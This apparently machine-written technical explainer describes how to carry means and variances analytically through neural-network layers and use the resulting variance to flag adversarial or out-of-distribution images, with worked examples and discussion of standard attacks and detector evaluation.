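# Detecting adversarial examples by propagating variance analytically through a neural network

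## What is propagated, and what is the detector meant to catch?

Variance propagation attaches an error bar to a neural network's output. An ordinary network computes one number for each unit, its activation, and passes it to the next layer. Variance propagation also computes a variance for each unit, which measures how much the activation would vary if the input or the network's weights were slightly different. Formulas update both numbers layer by layer, so one pass through the network gives both a prediction and its variance.

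Several research groups have proposed using this propagated variance to flag suspect inputs. If the variance is unusually large, the input may be an adversarial example, which someone has changed slightly so that the network misclassifies it. It may also be an out-of-distribution input, of a kind that the training data did not contain, such as a photograph of clothing given to a digit classifier.

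### Why a plain network has no error bar

An image classifier takes in pixel values and outputs one number per class. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write this as F(x) = softmax(Z(x)), where Z(x) is the raw scores, called logits, and softmax rescales them into positive numbers that sum to one. The class with the largest number becomes the label, and that number can be read as the network's confidence. It is a point estimate, so if the network gives 0.97 for "panda", we can't tell from the output whether a slightly different photograph or set of weights would have given 0.96 or 0.40. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, add that such networks are often poorly calibrated, meaning that their confidence does not match how often they are right.

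An error bar on a network's output depends on what the analyst assumes can vary. To model input uncertainty, the analyst treats each pixel as a Gaussian (bell-curve) random variable, with the observed value as its mean and a chosen variance, and keeps the weights fixed. To model weight uncertainty, the analyst treats the weights as random, as in a Bayesian neural network, where training produces a mean and a variance for every weight. Much of the literature calls these, roughly, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that more training data would reduce.

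A detector behaves differently depending on whether it propagates uncertainty in the input or in the weights. In a unit that multiplies one input by one weight, the input's variance is multiplied by the square of the weight, while the weight's variance is multiplied by the square of the input. A large output variance under input uncertainty therefore means that the network's output changes sharply with small changes to the input. Under weight uncertainty, it means that the output depends on weights the training data did not determine precisely, or simply that the input produces large activations. Neither variance directly measures the attacker's change, because the detector receives only the altered image, not the original.

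There are also two ways to compute the variance once its source is chosen. Monte Carlo sampling runs the network many times, each time with freshly drawn weights, noise or dropout masks (random patterns of switched-off units), and measures the variance of the outputs. This is simple, but computation grows with the number of runs, and the estimate is noisy. A variance estimated from 50 Gaussian draws has a standard error of about 20% of its value. Analytic propagation replaces the repeated runs with formulas. Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026) report in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* that their version takes as much computation as two to three ordinary forward passes. The result is approximate because the formulas usually assume that activations are Gaussian and vary independently. Sampled and analytic variances can therefore disagree on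 the same input, so evidence about one may not apply to the other.

### Adversarial examples and the people who make them

The best-known adversarial example is a picture of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to the picture, which changed the label it received from GoogLeNet, a large image classifier. The pattern moved each pixel value by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and a person cannot see the difference. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that GoogLeNet classified the altered panda as a gibbon.

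Goodfellow and colleagues explain how a small change to an image can have a large effect on a network. A unit in the network adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. If there are n inputs, the weights have average size m, and the attacker moves every input by ε in whichever direction raises the total, then the total rises by εmn. With many thousands of pixels, the total can change a lot even though no single pixel has changed visibly. An adversarial example is quite unlike an image with random noise of the same size per pixel, because random noise changes the total far less: its contributions mostly cancel, and the expected change is zero.

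Networks often make these mistakes with high confidence. In one of their experiments on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial images and gave its answers an average confidence of 97.6%. The allowed change there was much larger, a quarter of the pixel range, though people could still read the digits. Such confident mistakes are a large part of the reason to look beyond softmax confidence for a warning sign.

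Three attacks recur throughout the literature on detection:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, computes how the network's loss changes with each pixel and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss: $x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$, where J is the loss, θ the weights and y the true label.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point near the image and takes many small steps of the FGSM kind, each time pulling the result back inside the permitted range of change.
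- The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that makes the network give a wrong label of the attacker's choosing, by minimising the size of the change plus a penalty that vanishes once the wrong class wins.

The basic iterative method (BIM) is PGD without the random start. AutoAttack runs four different attacks together, and Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe it in *USAD* as widely adopted for evaluating robustness. FGSM is the weakest of these attacks. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that its inventors never meant it as a strong test and that many defences achieve near-perfect results against it, so testing a detector only against FGSM gives weak evidence that it works.

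The Carlini-Wagner attack lets the attacker choose the margin by which the wrong class must win, and so adjust how confident the mistake looks. A detector that relies on adversarial examples being close to the boundary between two classes may therefore work well at one margin and fail at another.

Any claim about catching attacks needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). Capabilities are usually defined by a limit on the size of the change to the image, commonly measured as the number of pixels altered (L0), the Euclidean distance between the two images (L2) or the largest change to any single pixel value (L∞). For instance, an L∞ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 on a 0–255 scale.

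Evaluations of detectors most often go wrong in what they assume the attacker knows. A white-box attacker can see the model's parameters and gradients, while a black-box attacker cannot but may still send queries and observe the answers. Either kind of attacker may or may not know that a detector exists. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account and aims to fool both the classifier and the detector. Carlini and colleagues argue that defenders should routinely assume an adaptive attacker, and that tests against non-adaptive attacks are "of very limited utility".

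They also warn of gradient masking, where a defence distorts the gradients that an attack follows. The attack then fails even though adversarial examples are as plentiful as before. One symptom is that attacks without gradient access outperform attacks with it, which should almost never happen.

### From a variance to an alarm

The detector computes the propagated variance v(x) for an input x and flags x if v(x) exceeds a threshold τ. A network with ten classes has ten output variances, so the designer must also decide how to reduce them to one score, for example by taking their mean or by using only the variance of the predicted class.

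The detection rate (or true positive rate) is the share of adversarial inputs that the rule flags, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold τ raises both. A designer can fix the false positive rate in advance by scoring a set of legitimate inputs and setting τ so that, say, 5% of the scores exceed it. The rate will stay near 5% only if later legitimate inputs resemble that set.

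When attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can mean that most alarms are false. Suppose a detector receives 10,000 legitimate images and 100 adversarial ones, and flags 500 of the legitimate images and 90 of the adversarial ones. Its detection rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 5%, but only about 15% of its alarms are real.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off by plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate as τ varies. Carlini and colleagues recommend one for any defence that rejects inputs. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate one. A perfect detector reaches 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means that the score is informative but tends to be higher for legitimate inputs. AUROC averages over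 thresholds that nobody would use in practice, so two detectors with the same AUROC can have very different detection rates at a false positive rate of 1%.

The word "variance" has more than one meaning in this literature. A propagated variance is computed for a single input, whereas Zhou and colleagues measure the spread of features across a batch of inputs to test whether the batch contains attacks. They caution that harmless changes in the data can cause false alarms if they alter the measured quantity, and this applies to propagated variance too.

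### Unfamiliar inputs are a different target

Researchers often test the same score on out-of-distribution inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways an input can differ from the training data. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a class absent from the training data, so no available label is correct, as when a cat-or-dog classifier is given an image of an aeroplane. Under covariate shift, the classes stay the same but their appearance changes, for example from handwritten to printed characters. An adversarial example such as the altered panda keeps its original class, so the correct label is still available, and surveys tend to group such examples with covariate shift. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) lists adversarial defence as an application of detecting covariate shift, and *Out-of-Distribution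 Data* (2024) places adversarial robustness in the same category.

That classification leaves out the more important difference, which is that an adversarial example comes from an attacker. The attacker finds it by searching through the network's responses, and can use the search to raise confidence or lower variance if that helps. The aeroplane was not chosen to get past the detector, so success on unfamiliar inputs like it is weak evidence that the detector will catch attacks.

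Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, ran both tests on the same 14 networks, trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The unfamiliar inputs were house numbers from the SVHN dataset, and the attack was non-adaptive PGD. None of the scores below is a sampled or analytic variance, but the comparison shows how much a score's performance can differ between the two tasks. The numbers are AUROC.

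| Score | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 | 0.890 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 | 0.889 |
| Embedding drift | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 | 0.768 |

Low softmax confidence detects house numbers (SVHN) well but attacks very poorly, because PGD pushes the wrong class to very high confidence. Flagging high confidence instead would give 0.977 on the strongest attack but only 0.110 on SVHN. Embedding drift, which measures how far the activations just before the output move when the image undergoes mild changes such as blurring, does better on attacks than on house numbers. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far those activations lie from the clusters that the training classes form, does reasonably well on both, so the two tasks are compatible, though they need separate tests.

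Li and colleagues go further and doubt that uncertainty is the right tool even for unfamiliar inputs. They argue that uncertainty about which label to assign is different from uncertainty about whether the input belongs to the training distribution. An ambiguous image can be hard to label even when it clearly belongs to that distribution. A network trained only to tell cars from trucks may confidently call a dog a truck, because it was never trained to recognize what sets dogs apart. Li and colleagues extend the criticism to Bayesian methods, so it applies to weight uncertainty as well as softmax scores.

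### Where the idea came from

Physicists and engineers were carrying measurement errors through their calculations long before neural networks existed. If a circle has a measured radius of 10 cm, give or take 0.1 cm, the error in its area is roughly the slope of the area formula times 0.1, or about 6 cm² on an area of 314 cm². *Analytical Uncertainty Propagation in Neural Networks* (2025) applies this technique almost directly to trained networks. Its method treats the input as uncertain, needs only the network's weights and biases, and requires no retraining.

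The usual starting point for neural networks is Frey and Hinton's *Variational Learning in Nonlinear Gaussian Belief Networks* (1999), which works out what happens to a Gaussian input as it passes through several types of unit. For linear units, on-off units and rectified units (which output zero for any negative input), it gives the output's mean and variance in closed form. For a smooth S-shaped unit, it gives the mean but only an approximate upper bound on the variance. Frey and Hinton used the formulas to train generative models of images and to classify handwritten digits without slow random sampling, and did not consider attacks.

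According to Wright and colleagues, Gast and Roth used these rules in 2018 to train networks that represent noise in the input, and Wu and colleagues used them in 2019 to train Bayesian networks with random weights.

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, ran each image through a network 50 times with random units switched off (dropout) and treated a large variance across the runs as a hint of an attack. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) reports that an attacker who knew about the detector could defeat it. According to Wieczorek and colleagues, Postels and colleagues later replaced this repeated sampling with analytic propagation, which estimates the same kind of uncertainty in a single pass.

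## How are a mean and a variance carried through each layer?

Variance propagation needs a rule for each type of layer. Under input uncertainty, the computation starts from the variance the designer chose for the pixel noise. Gast and Roth, in *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks*, gave this noise a standard deviation of 0.01. Under weight uncertainty, the pixels may have zero variance, in which case the first layer's random weights introduce the initial variance.

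The rules for carrying a mean and a variance through addition and multiplication are exact when the quantities are independent. The methods differ mainly in how they handle layers that perform other operations, especially activation functions, and in whether they track the covariance between units.

### Linear and convolutional layers

A unit in a linear layer multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds up the products and adds a constant b, called the bias. If w and x vary independently, their product has mean $\mu_w\mu_x$, and its variance is the average of $(wx)^2$ minus the square of that mean. The average of $x^2$ is $\sigma_x^2+\mu_x^2$, and likewise for w, so the variance of the product is

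$$(\sigma_w^2+\mu_w^2)(\sigma_x^2+\mu_x^2)-\mu_w^2\mu_x^2=\mu_w^2\sigma_x^2+\sigma_w^2\mu_x^2+\sigma_w^2\sigma_x^2.$$

Variances of independent quantities add, so Wieczorek and colleagues sum this over all the inputs and add the variance of the bias:

$$\mu_y=\sum_i \mu_{w_i}\mu_{x_i}+\mu_b,\qquad \sigma_y^2=\sum_i\left(\mu_{w_i}^2\sigma_{x_i}^2+\sigma_{w_i}^2\mu_{x_i}^2+\sigma_{w_i}^2\sigma_{x_i}^2\right)+\sigma_b^2.$$

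The term $\mu_w^2\sigma_x^2$ passes on the input's uncertainty. The term $\sigma_w^2\mu_x^2$ adds uncertainty from the weight, and $\sigma_w^2\sigma_x^2$ arises because the weight and the input both vary. For a weight with mean 2 and variance 0.01 and an input with mean 3 and variance 0.04, the three terms are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.0004.

If the weights are fixed, only $\mu_w^2\sigma_x^2$ remains, and the pixel values no longer affect the variance. A network made only of linear layers would then give every image the same propagated variance. Under input uncertainty, any difference in variance between images therefore comes from the nonlinear layers, so the choice of rule for those layers matters a great deal. Under weight uncertainty, the variance depends on the image even in a linear layer, through $\mu_x^2$.

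A convolutional layer applies one small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image. This is still a linear operation, so the same rule holds. With fixed weights, one ordinary convolution applies the filter to the means, and a second applies the squared weights to the variances. *Feed-forward Uncertainty Propagation in Belief and Neural Networks* (Shekhovtsov, Flach and Busta, 2018) implements it this way. If the weights are random, all positions share the same random filter, so their outputs are correlated even when the pixels are independent. A method that stores only variances loses this correlation.

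The product rule also covers dropout. If a unit with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ stays on with probability $q$, its variance after dropout is $q\sigma^2+q(1-q)\mu^2$. For example, a unit with a mean of 3 and no variance before dropout has a variance of 1.44 afterward if $q=0.8$.

### Activation functions

After the linear step, the unit applies an activation function g to the total. The most common choice is ReLU, which returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. A Gaussian that goes through ReLU does not stay Gaussian, because ReLU moves all the probability below zero to exactly zero.

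The delta method avoids this difficulty by replacing g with its tangent line at the mean:

$$\mu_y=g(\mu),\qquad \sigma_y^2=g'(\mu)^2\,\sigma^2.$$

The slope of ReLU is 1 above zero and 0 below it, so the delta method keeps all of a unit's variance when its mean is positive and none when its mean is negative. The measurement-error technique in *Analytical Uncertainty Propagation in Neural Networks* also multiplies an error by a slope. The delta method takes little compute, works for any differentiable function and does not require a Gaussian input. It becomes inaccurate when the input varies enough for the slope to change across its range.

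Diamzon and Venturi (2025), in *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models*, apply the delta method to input noise in networks with leaky ReLU, a variant whose slope below zero is small (0.01 in their case) instead of zero. Once every activation function is a straight line, the whole network is linear in the noise. Each output is then its usual value plus a weighted sum of the input perturbations, $m_j+\sum_n q_{jn}z_n$. If each perturbation is uniform between −β and β, and all are independent, the output variance is

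$$\mathrm{Var}(g_j)=\frac{\beta^2}{3}\sum_n q_{jn}^2.$$

The same linear form also gives them the full probability density of each output, which a mean and variance alone would not determine.

Diamzon and Venturi's error analysis shows that the tangent-line approximation is exact if the noise never pushes a unit's total across zero, however large the noise is. If a total does cross zero, the error is the change in slope multiplied by the perturbed total. Each layer receives the errors of the layers before it and adds its own. Diamzon and Venturi argue that these errors tend to cancel as they pass through a deep network, which would explain why their variances stay close to those from Monte Carlo sampling in the networks they tried.

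The alternative is to compute the true mean and variance of g's output. This requires assuming a distribution for the total, usually a Gaussian. People commonly justify this, as Wright and colleagues do, by saying that a unit adds up many inputs and that sums of many quantities tend towards a Gaussian. Wright and colleagues also say that a theory of when this approximation applies is an open question.

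For ReLU, Frey and Hinton's formulas give the exact moments. With a = μ/σ,

$$\mu_y=\mu\,\Phi(a)+\sigma\,\phi(a),$$

$$\sigma_y^2=(\mu^2+\sigma^2)\,\Phi(a)+\mu\sigma\,\phi(a)-\mu_y^2.$$

Here φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at a, and Φ(a) is the area under it to the left of a. For ReLU, Φ(a) is also the probability that the total is positive. When the mean is many standard deviations above zero, Φ is close to 1, φ is close to 0, and the mean and variance pass through almost unchanged. When the mean is far below zero, the output mean and variance are both close to zero. The delta method gives nearly the same answer in these two cases, but not in between. At μ = 0 the exact variance is 0.34σ², while the delta method gives σ² if it uses the slope to the right of zero and 0 if it uses the slope to the left.

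Gast and Roth derive exact moments using a general procedure called assumed density filtering. After each layer, the procedure replaces the true distribution of the activations with the independent Gaussians closest to it in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which are those with the same means and variances. Gast and Roth handle leaky ReLU by writing it as ReLU(x) − c·ReLU(−x), where c is the small slope, and combining the ReLU formulas. They also add 0.0001 to every variance in every layer for numerical reasons.

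Rounding errors can make the computed ReLU variance negative, because the formula has both positive and negative terms. Shekhovtsov and colleagues note that the variance is σ² times a function of a alone, and they replace that function with a fitted S-shaped curve that is never negative. The approximation is rough at the ReLU's bend, where μ = 0, giving 0.5σ² instead of 0.34σ².

Other activation functions have their own formulas. For GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers, Wright and colleagues derive the mean in closed form and the variance as an infinite series. Wieczorek and colleagues use a later closed form for the variance. The sigmoid S, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, has no closed-form mean, so "exact moments" is a generous name for what people compute there. A standard approximation is

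$$\mu_y\approx S\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\pi\sigma^2/8}}\right),$$

which moves the output mean towards 0.5 as the input becomes more uncertain.

An example from Shekhovtsov and colleagues shows how much this correction can matter. A sigmoid unit should switch on only if two parts of an object are both present, such as the wheel and the roof of a car. If each part is independently present with probability 0.5, both are present with probability 0.25. The unit's true average output is 0.26, but an ordinary network gives 0.05 because it feeds the two averages straight into the sigmoid.

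### A worked example

As an example, a network with fixed weights has two independent Gaussian inputs, x₁ and x₂, with means 1.0 and 0.9 and a variance of 0.04 each (a standard deviation of 0.2). Its hidden units are d = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and s = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and its output is s − 2d.

The linear step is exact. The total x₁ − x₂ has mean 0.10 and variance 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, and x₁ + x₂ has mean 1.90 and the same variance. The two totals are uncorrelated because x₁ contributes +0.04 to their covariance and x₂ contributes −0.04. Uncorrelated Gaussian totals are independent, so any disagreement between the methods must come from ReLU.

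| Method | Difference unit: mean | Difference unit: variance | Sum unit: mean | Sum unit: variance | Output: mean | Output: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta method | 0.10 | 0.080 | 1.90 | 0.080 | 1.70 | 0.40 |
| Exact moments | 0.170 | 0.039 | 1.90 | 0.080 | 1.56 | 0.237 |

The output variance is the variance of the sum unit plus four times that of the difference unit, because multiplying a value by 2 multiplies its variance by 4. The delta method gives 0.080 + 4 × 0.080 = 0.40. Exact moments give 0.080 + 4 × 0.039, or about 0.237, which is the true variance for this network, apart from rounding.

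The gap comes from ReLU's bend at zero. The total x₁ − x₂ has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.28, so it is negative about 36% of the time, and ReLU turns these negative values into zero. The delta method replaces ReLU with its tangent line at 0.10, which has slope 1 everywhere, so it treats the unit as if it could output −0.1 or −0.3. Those impossible values lower the estimated mean and roughly double the estimated variance. The two methods agree on the sum unit because its mean is almost seven standard deviations above the bend.

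The delta method can also underestimate the variance. If x₁ falls from 1.0 to 0.8, the mean of x₁ − x₂ becomes −0.10. The tangent line is now flat, so the delta method assigns the difference unit no variance, and the output variance drops from 0.40 to 0.08. Exact moments give 0.148, because the unit's input is still positive 36% of the time. The delta-method score jumps by a factor of five as x₁ passes 0.9, while the exact score changes smoothly and equals 0.189 at that point. One switch matters less in a real network with thousands of units, but a detector built on the delta method still has these jumps.

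In the example, using exact moments also changes the prediction, from 1.70 to 1.56. Petersen, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation*, consider this a defect because the shifted means can lead to poor predictions in an ordinarily trained network. Wieczorek and colleagues see it as an advantage. They compare their method with Streamlining, an earlier method that uses tangent lines throughout and so keeps the ordinary network's means until the final layer. They find that Streamlining is no better than the ordinary network at deciding when to abstain. The two positions do not conflict directly, because the networks Wieczorek and colleagues used learned random weights during training. A detector can avoid the problem by taking the label from an ordinary pass and only the variance from the exact-moment pass.

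### Pooling and normalisation

Many image classifiers shrink their activations by pooling. Average pooling replaces a small patch with its average, which is a linear operation and needs no new rule. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in the patch. For two Gaussian values, the mean and variance of the larger one have closed forms. Let $s^2=\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_1,x_2)$ be the variance of their difference, and let $a=(\mu_1-\mu_2)/s$. Then

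$$\mu_y=\mu_1\Phi(a)+\mu_2\Phi(-a)+s\,\phi(a),$$

$$\sigma_y^2=\Phi(a)\,(\mu_1^2+\sigma_1^2)+\Phi(-a)\,(\mu_2^2+\sigma_2^2)+s\,\phi(a)\,(\mu_1+\mu_2)-\mu_y^2.$$

In this formula, Φ(a) is the probability that x₁ is the larger value. For two independent values with mean 0 and variance 1, the larger has mean 0.56 and variance 0.68, so max-pooling raises the mean and lowers the variance. If one value is almost certain to be larger, the formula returns that value's mean and variance.

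A typical patch has four values or more, so Gast and Roth apply the formula repeatedly, first to horizontal neighbours and then vertically to the results. This is an approximation, because the larger of two Gaussian variables is not Gaussian. An earlier scheme processes the values in order of their means to reduce the error, but Gast and Roth found that the order did not significantly affect performance. Wright and colleagues avoid this approximation by replacing the pooling layers in their MNIST network with convolutions that skip positions, which shrink the image through a linear operation.

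Batch normalisation subtracts a stored mean from each activation, divides by a stored standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. These numbers are all fixed at test time, so the layer is linear apart from a constant shift, and Petersen and colleagues treat it that way. They multiply the variance by the square of the ratio of the learned scale to the stored standard deviation.

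Layer normalisation, which transformers use, is harder because it computes the mean and spread afresh from the D units of the current input:

$$y=\gamma\,\frac{x-m(x)}{\sqrt{s^2(x)+\epsilon}}+\beta.$$

Here m(x) and s²(x) are the mean and variance across the units, γ and β are the learned scale and shift, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The denominator depends on x, so it is uncertain too. Streamlining computes the denominator from the means alone. Wieczorek and colleagues replace s²(x) with its expected value:

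$$\mathbb{E}[s^2(x)]=s^2(\mu)+\left(1-\tfrac{1}{D}\right)\bar\sigma^2,$$

where $\bar\sigma^2$ is the average variance of the units. The units differ from one another partly because their means differ and partly because each is uncertain, and the formula adds these two sources. With the expected value in place, the denominator is a constant and the ordinary linear rule applies. If the means have a spread of s²(μ) = 1 and the average variance is 0.5, the denominator grows from 1 to about 1.22, and all the centred means shrink by 18%.

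Under this rule, the average variance after the layer, before the learned scale is applied, is at most $\bar\sigma^2/(s^2(\mu)+\bar\sigma^2)$, which is below 1 however much variance enters. A variance measured there is therefore closer to a ratio of uncertainty to total spread than to an absolute amount. This matters for detection scores read from inside a transformer, because two inputs with very different variances before the layer can have similar variances after it.

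### Residual connections and attention

A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so that y = x + h(x). The usual rule adds the means and adds the variances, which treats x and h(x) as independent even though the network computes h(x) from x. If x has variance σ² and h(x) = 0.5x, the true variance of y is 1.5²σ² = 2.25σ², but the rule gives σ² + 0.25σ² = 1.25σ². If h(x) = −0.5x, the true variance is only 0.25σ², and the rule still gives 1.25σ². Wieczorek and colleagues report that an exact rule exists when h is a single linear layer, but they use the independence rule for general blocks.

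Attention is the step in which a transformer mixes information between tokens, which for an image are small patches. The network computes a query, a key and a value for each token from the input. It compares queries with keys to get a matrix A of positive attention weights, with each row summing to one, and each token then receives the weighted average of the values. The linear rule does not apply to the product of queries and keys, because both depend on the same input and their product is quadratic in it.

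Streamlining and the method of Wieczorek and colleagues both take a shortcut here. They compute A from the means only and treat it as certain, so that variance travels through the values alone. For token i,

$$\mu_{y_i}=\sum_j A_{ij}\,\mu_{v_j},\qquad \sigma_{y_i}^2=\sum_j A_{ij}^2\,\sigma_{v_j}^2.$$

A token that attends to a single other token receives all of that token's variance, while one that attends equally to 100 tokens of equal variance receives only a hundredth of one token's variance, because independent errors average out.

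The shortcut ignores uncertainty in the attention weights. When a token divides its attention between two others, whose values are exactly 0 and 10, and the weight on the 10 has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the result has a standard deviation of 1. The shortcut gives 0 because neither value is uncertain. This omission could matter for adversarial examples that exploit uncertainty in the weights by redirecting attention.

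### From logits to class probabilities

The last layer gives a mean and a variance for each logit. To turn these into class probabilities, Wieczorek and colleagues draw random logits from the propagated Gaussian, apply softmax to each draw and average the results. Only this final step uses Monte Carlo sampling. The variances of the logits are computed analytically, and the draws do not require extra runs of the network.

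Shekhovtosv and colleagues derive several formulas that avoid even this sampling. In the simplest, they divide each logit's mean by a factor that grows with its variance and then apply the usual softmax:

$$p=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\mu_k}{\sqrt{1+3\sigma_k^2/\pi^2}}\right).$$

Suppose two classes have logit means of 4 and 0. The predicted class gets a probability of 0.98 if the logits have no variance, and 0.88 if both have a variance of 10. The formula keeps the result close to an ordinary softmax while making uncertain predictions less confident. It is less accurate than their version based on the differences between pairs of logits, which they found slow to train with.

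Petersen and colleagues also compare classes in pairs. For Gaussian logits X and Y, the probability that X is larger is

$$P(X>Y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_X-\mu_Y}{\sqrt{\sigma_X^2+\sigma_Y^2-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)}}\right).$$

The covariance term matters because noise that raises both logits equally does not change which one is larger. A score computed only from the separate variances would count such noise as uncertainty about the label.

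Gast and Roth instead treat the class probabilities themselves as uncertain. Their network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Its centre is the softmax of the mean logits, and its width is $c_1+c_2\sqrt{\sum_j m_j v_j}$, where $m_j$ is the softmax probability of class j, $v_j$ is the variance of its logit, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. This is one way to reduce ten output variances to a single score, weighting each class's variance by its softmax probability.

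### Which correlations to keep

Most of the rules above store one variance per unit and discard the covariances between units. This is called diagonal propagation, because the variances are the diagonal of the full covariance matrix. For example, if two units both copy an input x with variance σ², their sum has variance 4σ² and their difference has variance 0, but diagonal propagation gives 2σ² for both.

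Shekhovtsov and colleagues explain when the diagonal assumption is reasonable. If the inputs to a layer are independent and have equal variances, two units are uncorrelated when their weight vectors are orthogonal, as (1, −1) and (1, 1) are in the worked example. Random weight vectors with many entries are nearly orthogonal, so the assumption is plausible before training, but training can introduce correlations. In the convolutional networks they tested with input noise, the correlations were positive on average, and ignoring them made the propagated variance too small.

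Wright and colleagues keep the whole covariance matrix Σ. For a linear layer with fixed weights W, the rule is $\Sigma_y=W\Sigma_x W^\top$, which is exact. Their main contribution is a formula for what an activation function does to the covariance of two Gaussian totals with correlation ρ:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(z_i,z_j)=\sum_{k\ge 1}\frac{(\rho\,\sigma_i\sigma_j)^k}{k!}\,M_i^{(k)}M_j^{(k)}.$$

Here $M_i^{(k)}$ is the k-th derivative of unit i's mean output with respect to the mean of its total. For ReLU, the k = 1 term is the covariance of the two totals multiplied by Φ(aᵢ)Φ(aⱼ), the product of the probabilities that each total is positive. The delta method has the same structure but uses the slope at the mean, which is 0 or 1, instead of the average slope. Setting i = j and ρ = 1 gives the variance of a single unit. For the difference unit in the worked example, one term gives 0.033, two terms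 give 0.038, and the full series gives the exact value, 0.039. In practice a few terms are enough. In a test with two ReLU units of variance 1 and correlation 0.5, four terms left an error of at most 0.0004.

Keeping the full covariance of a layer with n units requires an n × n matrix, and passing that matrix through the next linear layer takes time proportional to n³. Wieczorek and colleagues estimate that in a typical vision transformer, keeping full covariances only within each token would take about a thousand times as much memory for activations, and keeping them between tokens as well would take about a hundred thousand times as much. They chose diagonal propagation for this reason.

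Petersen and colleagues show that the delta method offers a cheaper way to keep the correlations. If every activation function is a straight line, the whole network is linear near the input, and its slopes form a single matrix J, the Jacobian, with one row per output and one column per input. The output covariance is then

$$\Sigma_{\text{out}}=J\,\Sigma_{\text{in}}\,J^\top.$$

In the worked example, both hidden units are on, so the output is (x₁ + x₂) − 2(x₁ − x₂) = −x₁ + 3x₂. The Jacobian J is (−1, 3), and the output variance is 0.04 × (1 + 9) = 0.40, the same as before. This method doesn't require storing a covariance matrix for the hidden layers. Computing J takes about as much computation as running the network once per input or once per output, whichever is fewer, so a ten-class image classifier needs about ten runs.

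The name of their method, stable distribution propagation, refers to families of distributions that keep their shape when you add independent members or multiply them by constants. The Gaussian and Cauchy families are both stable. The Cauchy distribution's tails are so heavy that it has no finite mean or variance, so a method that computes exact moments cannot handle it. Petersen and colleagues instead carry a location and a scale. The location moves through the network as an ordinary activation would. To get the output scale, they multiply each input scale by the absolute value of its slope and add the results. With Cauchy inputs of scale 0.2, the example would have an output scale of 0.2 × (1 + 3) = 0.8.

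They also prove that, for a single ReLU, the tangent line gives the Gaussian with the smallest total variation distance from the true output, counting a single point as a Gaussian of zero width. This Gaussian therefore overlaps the true distribution as much as any Gaussian can. They argue that this makes errors less likely to build up over many layers. However, the theorem does not guarantee that the variance is right. In the worked example, the tangent-line Gaussian for the difference unit is the best by this measure, but its variance is twice the true one. Matching the variance is arguably more relevant for a detector that compares a variance with a threshold.

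The unscented transform evaluates the function at a small set of chosen inputs, called sigma points, and computes the mean and variance of the results, so it needs no slopes or special formulas. In its basic form, an input with d dimensions has 2d sigma points. If the dimensions are independent with equal variance σ², each sigma point changes one dimension by plus or minus $\sigma\sqrt d$ and leaves the others at their means. The points have exactly the same mean and covariance as the input distribution. They are not chosen at random, so the same input always gives the same variance, unlike in Monte Carlo sampling.

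In the worked example d is 2, so each of the four sigma points changes one input by 0.2 × √2, or about 0.283. The outputs are 1.417, 1.617, 2.183 and 0.851. Their mean is 1.52 and their variance is 0.227, close to the exact 1.56 and 0.237. The transform accounts for the bend because some of the points fall on the other side of it.

But it scales poorly to images. A 28 × 28 digit has 784 pixels and would need 1,568 runs of the network, far more than the 50 runs that Feinman and colleagues used for their sampled variance. Each sigma point would also move a single pixel by 28 standard deviations, too far to resemble small noise. An extra parameter can pull the points closer. A designer can also apply the transform to one layer at a time, but then each layer needs two evaluations per dimension and a square root of its covariance matrix.

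| Method | Main assumptions | Cost | Output variance in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal, delta method | Units are independent; activation functions are nearly straight over the spread of their inputs | About two ordinary passes | 0.40 |
| Diagonal, exact moments | Units are independent; totals are Gaussian | About two passes, plus slightly costlier activation functions | 0.237 |
| Full covariance, exact moments | Totals are jointly Gaussian | An n × n matrix per layer, with time growing as n³ | 0.237 |
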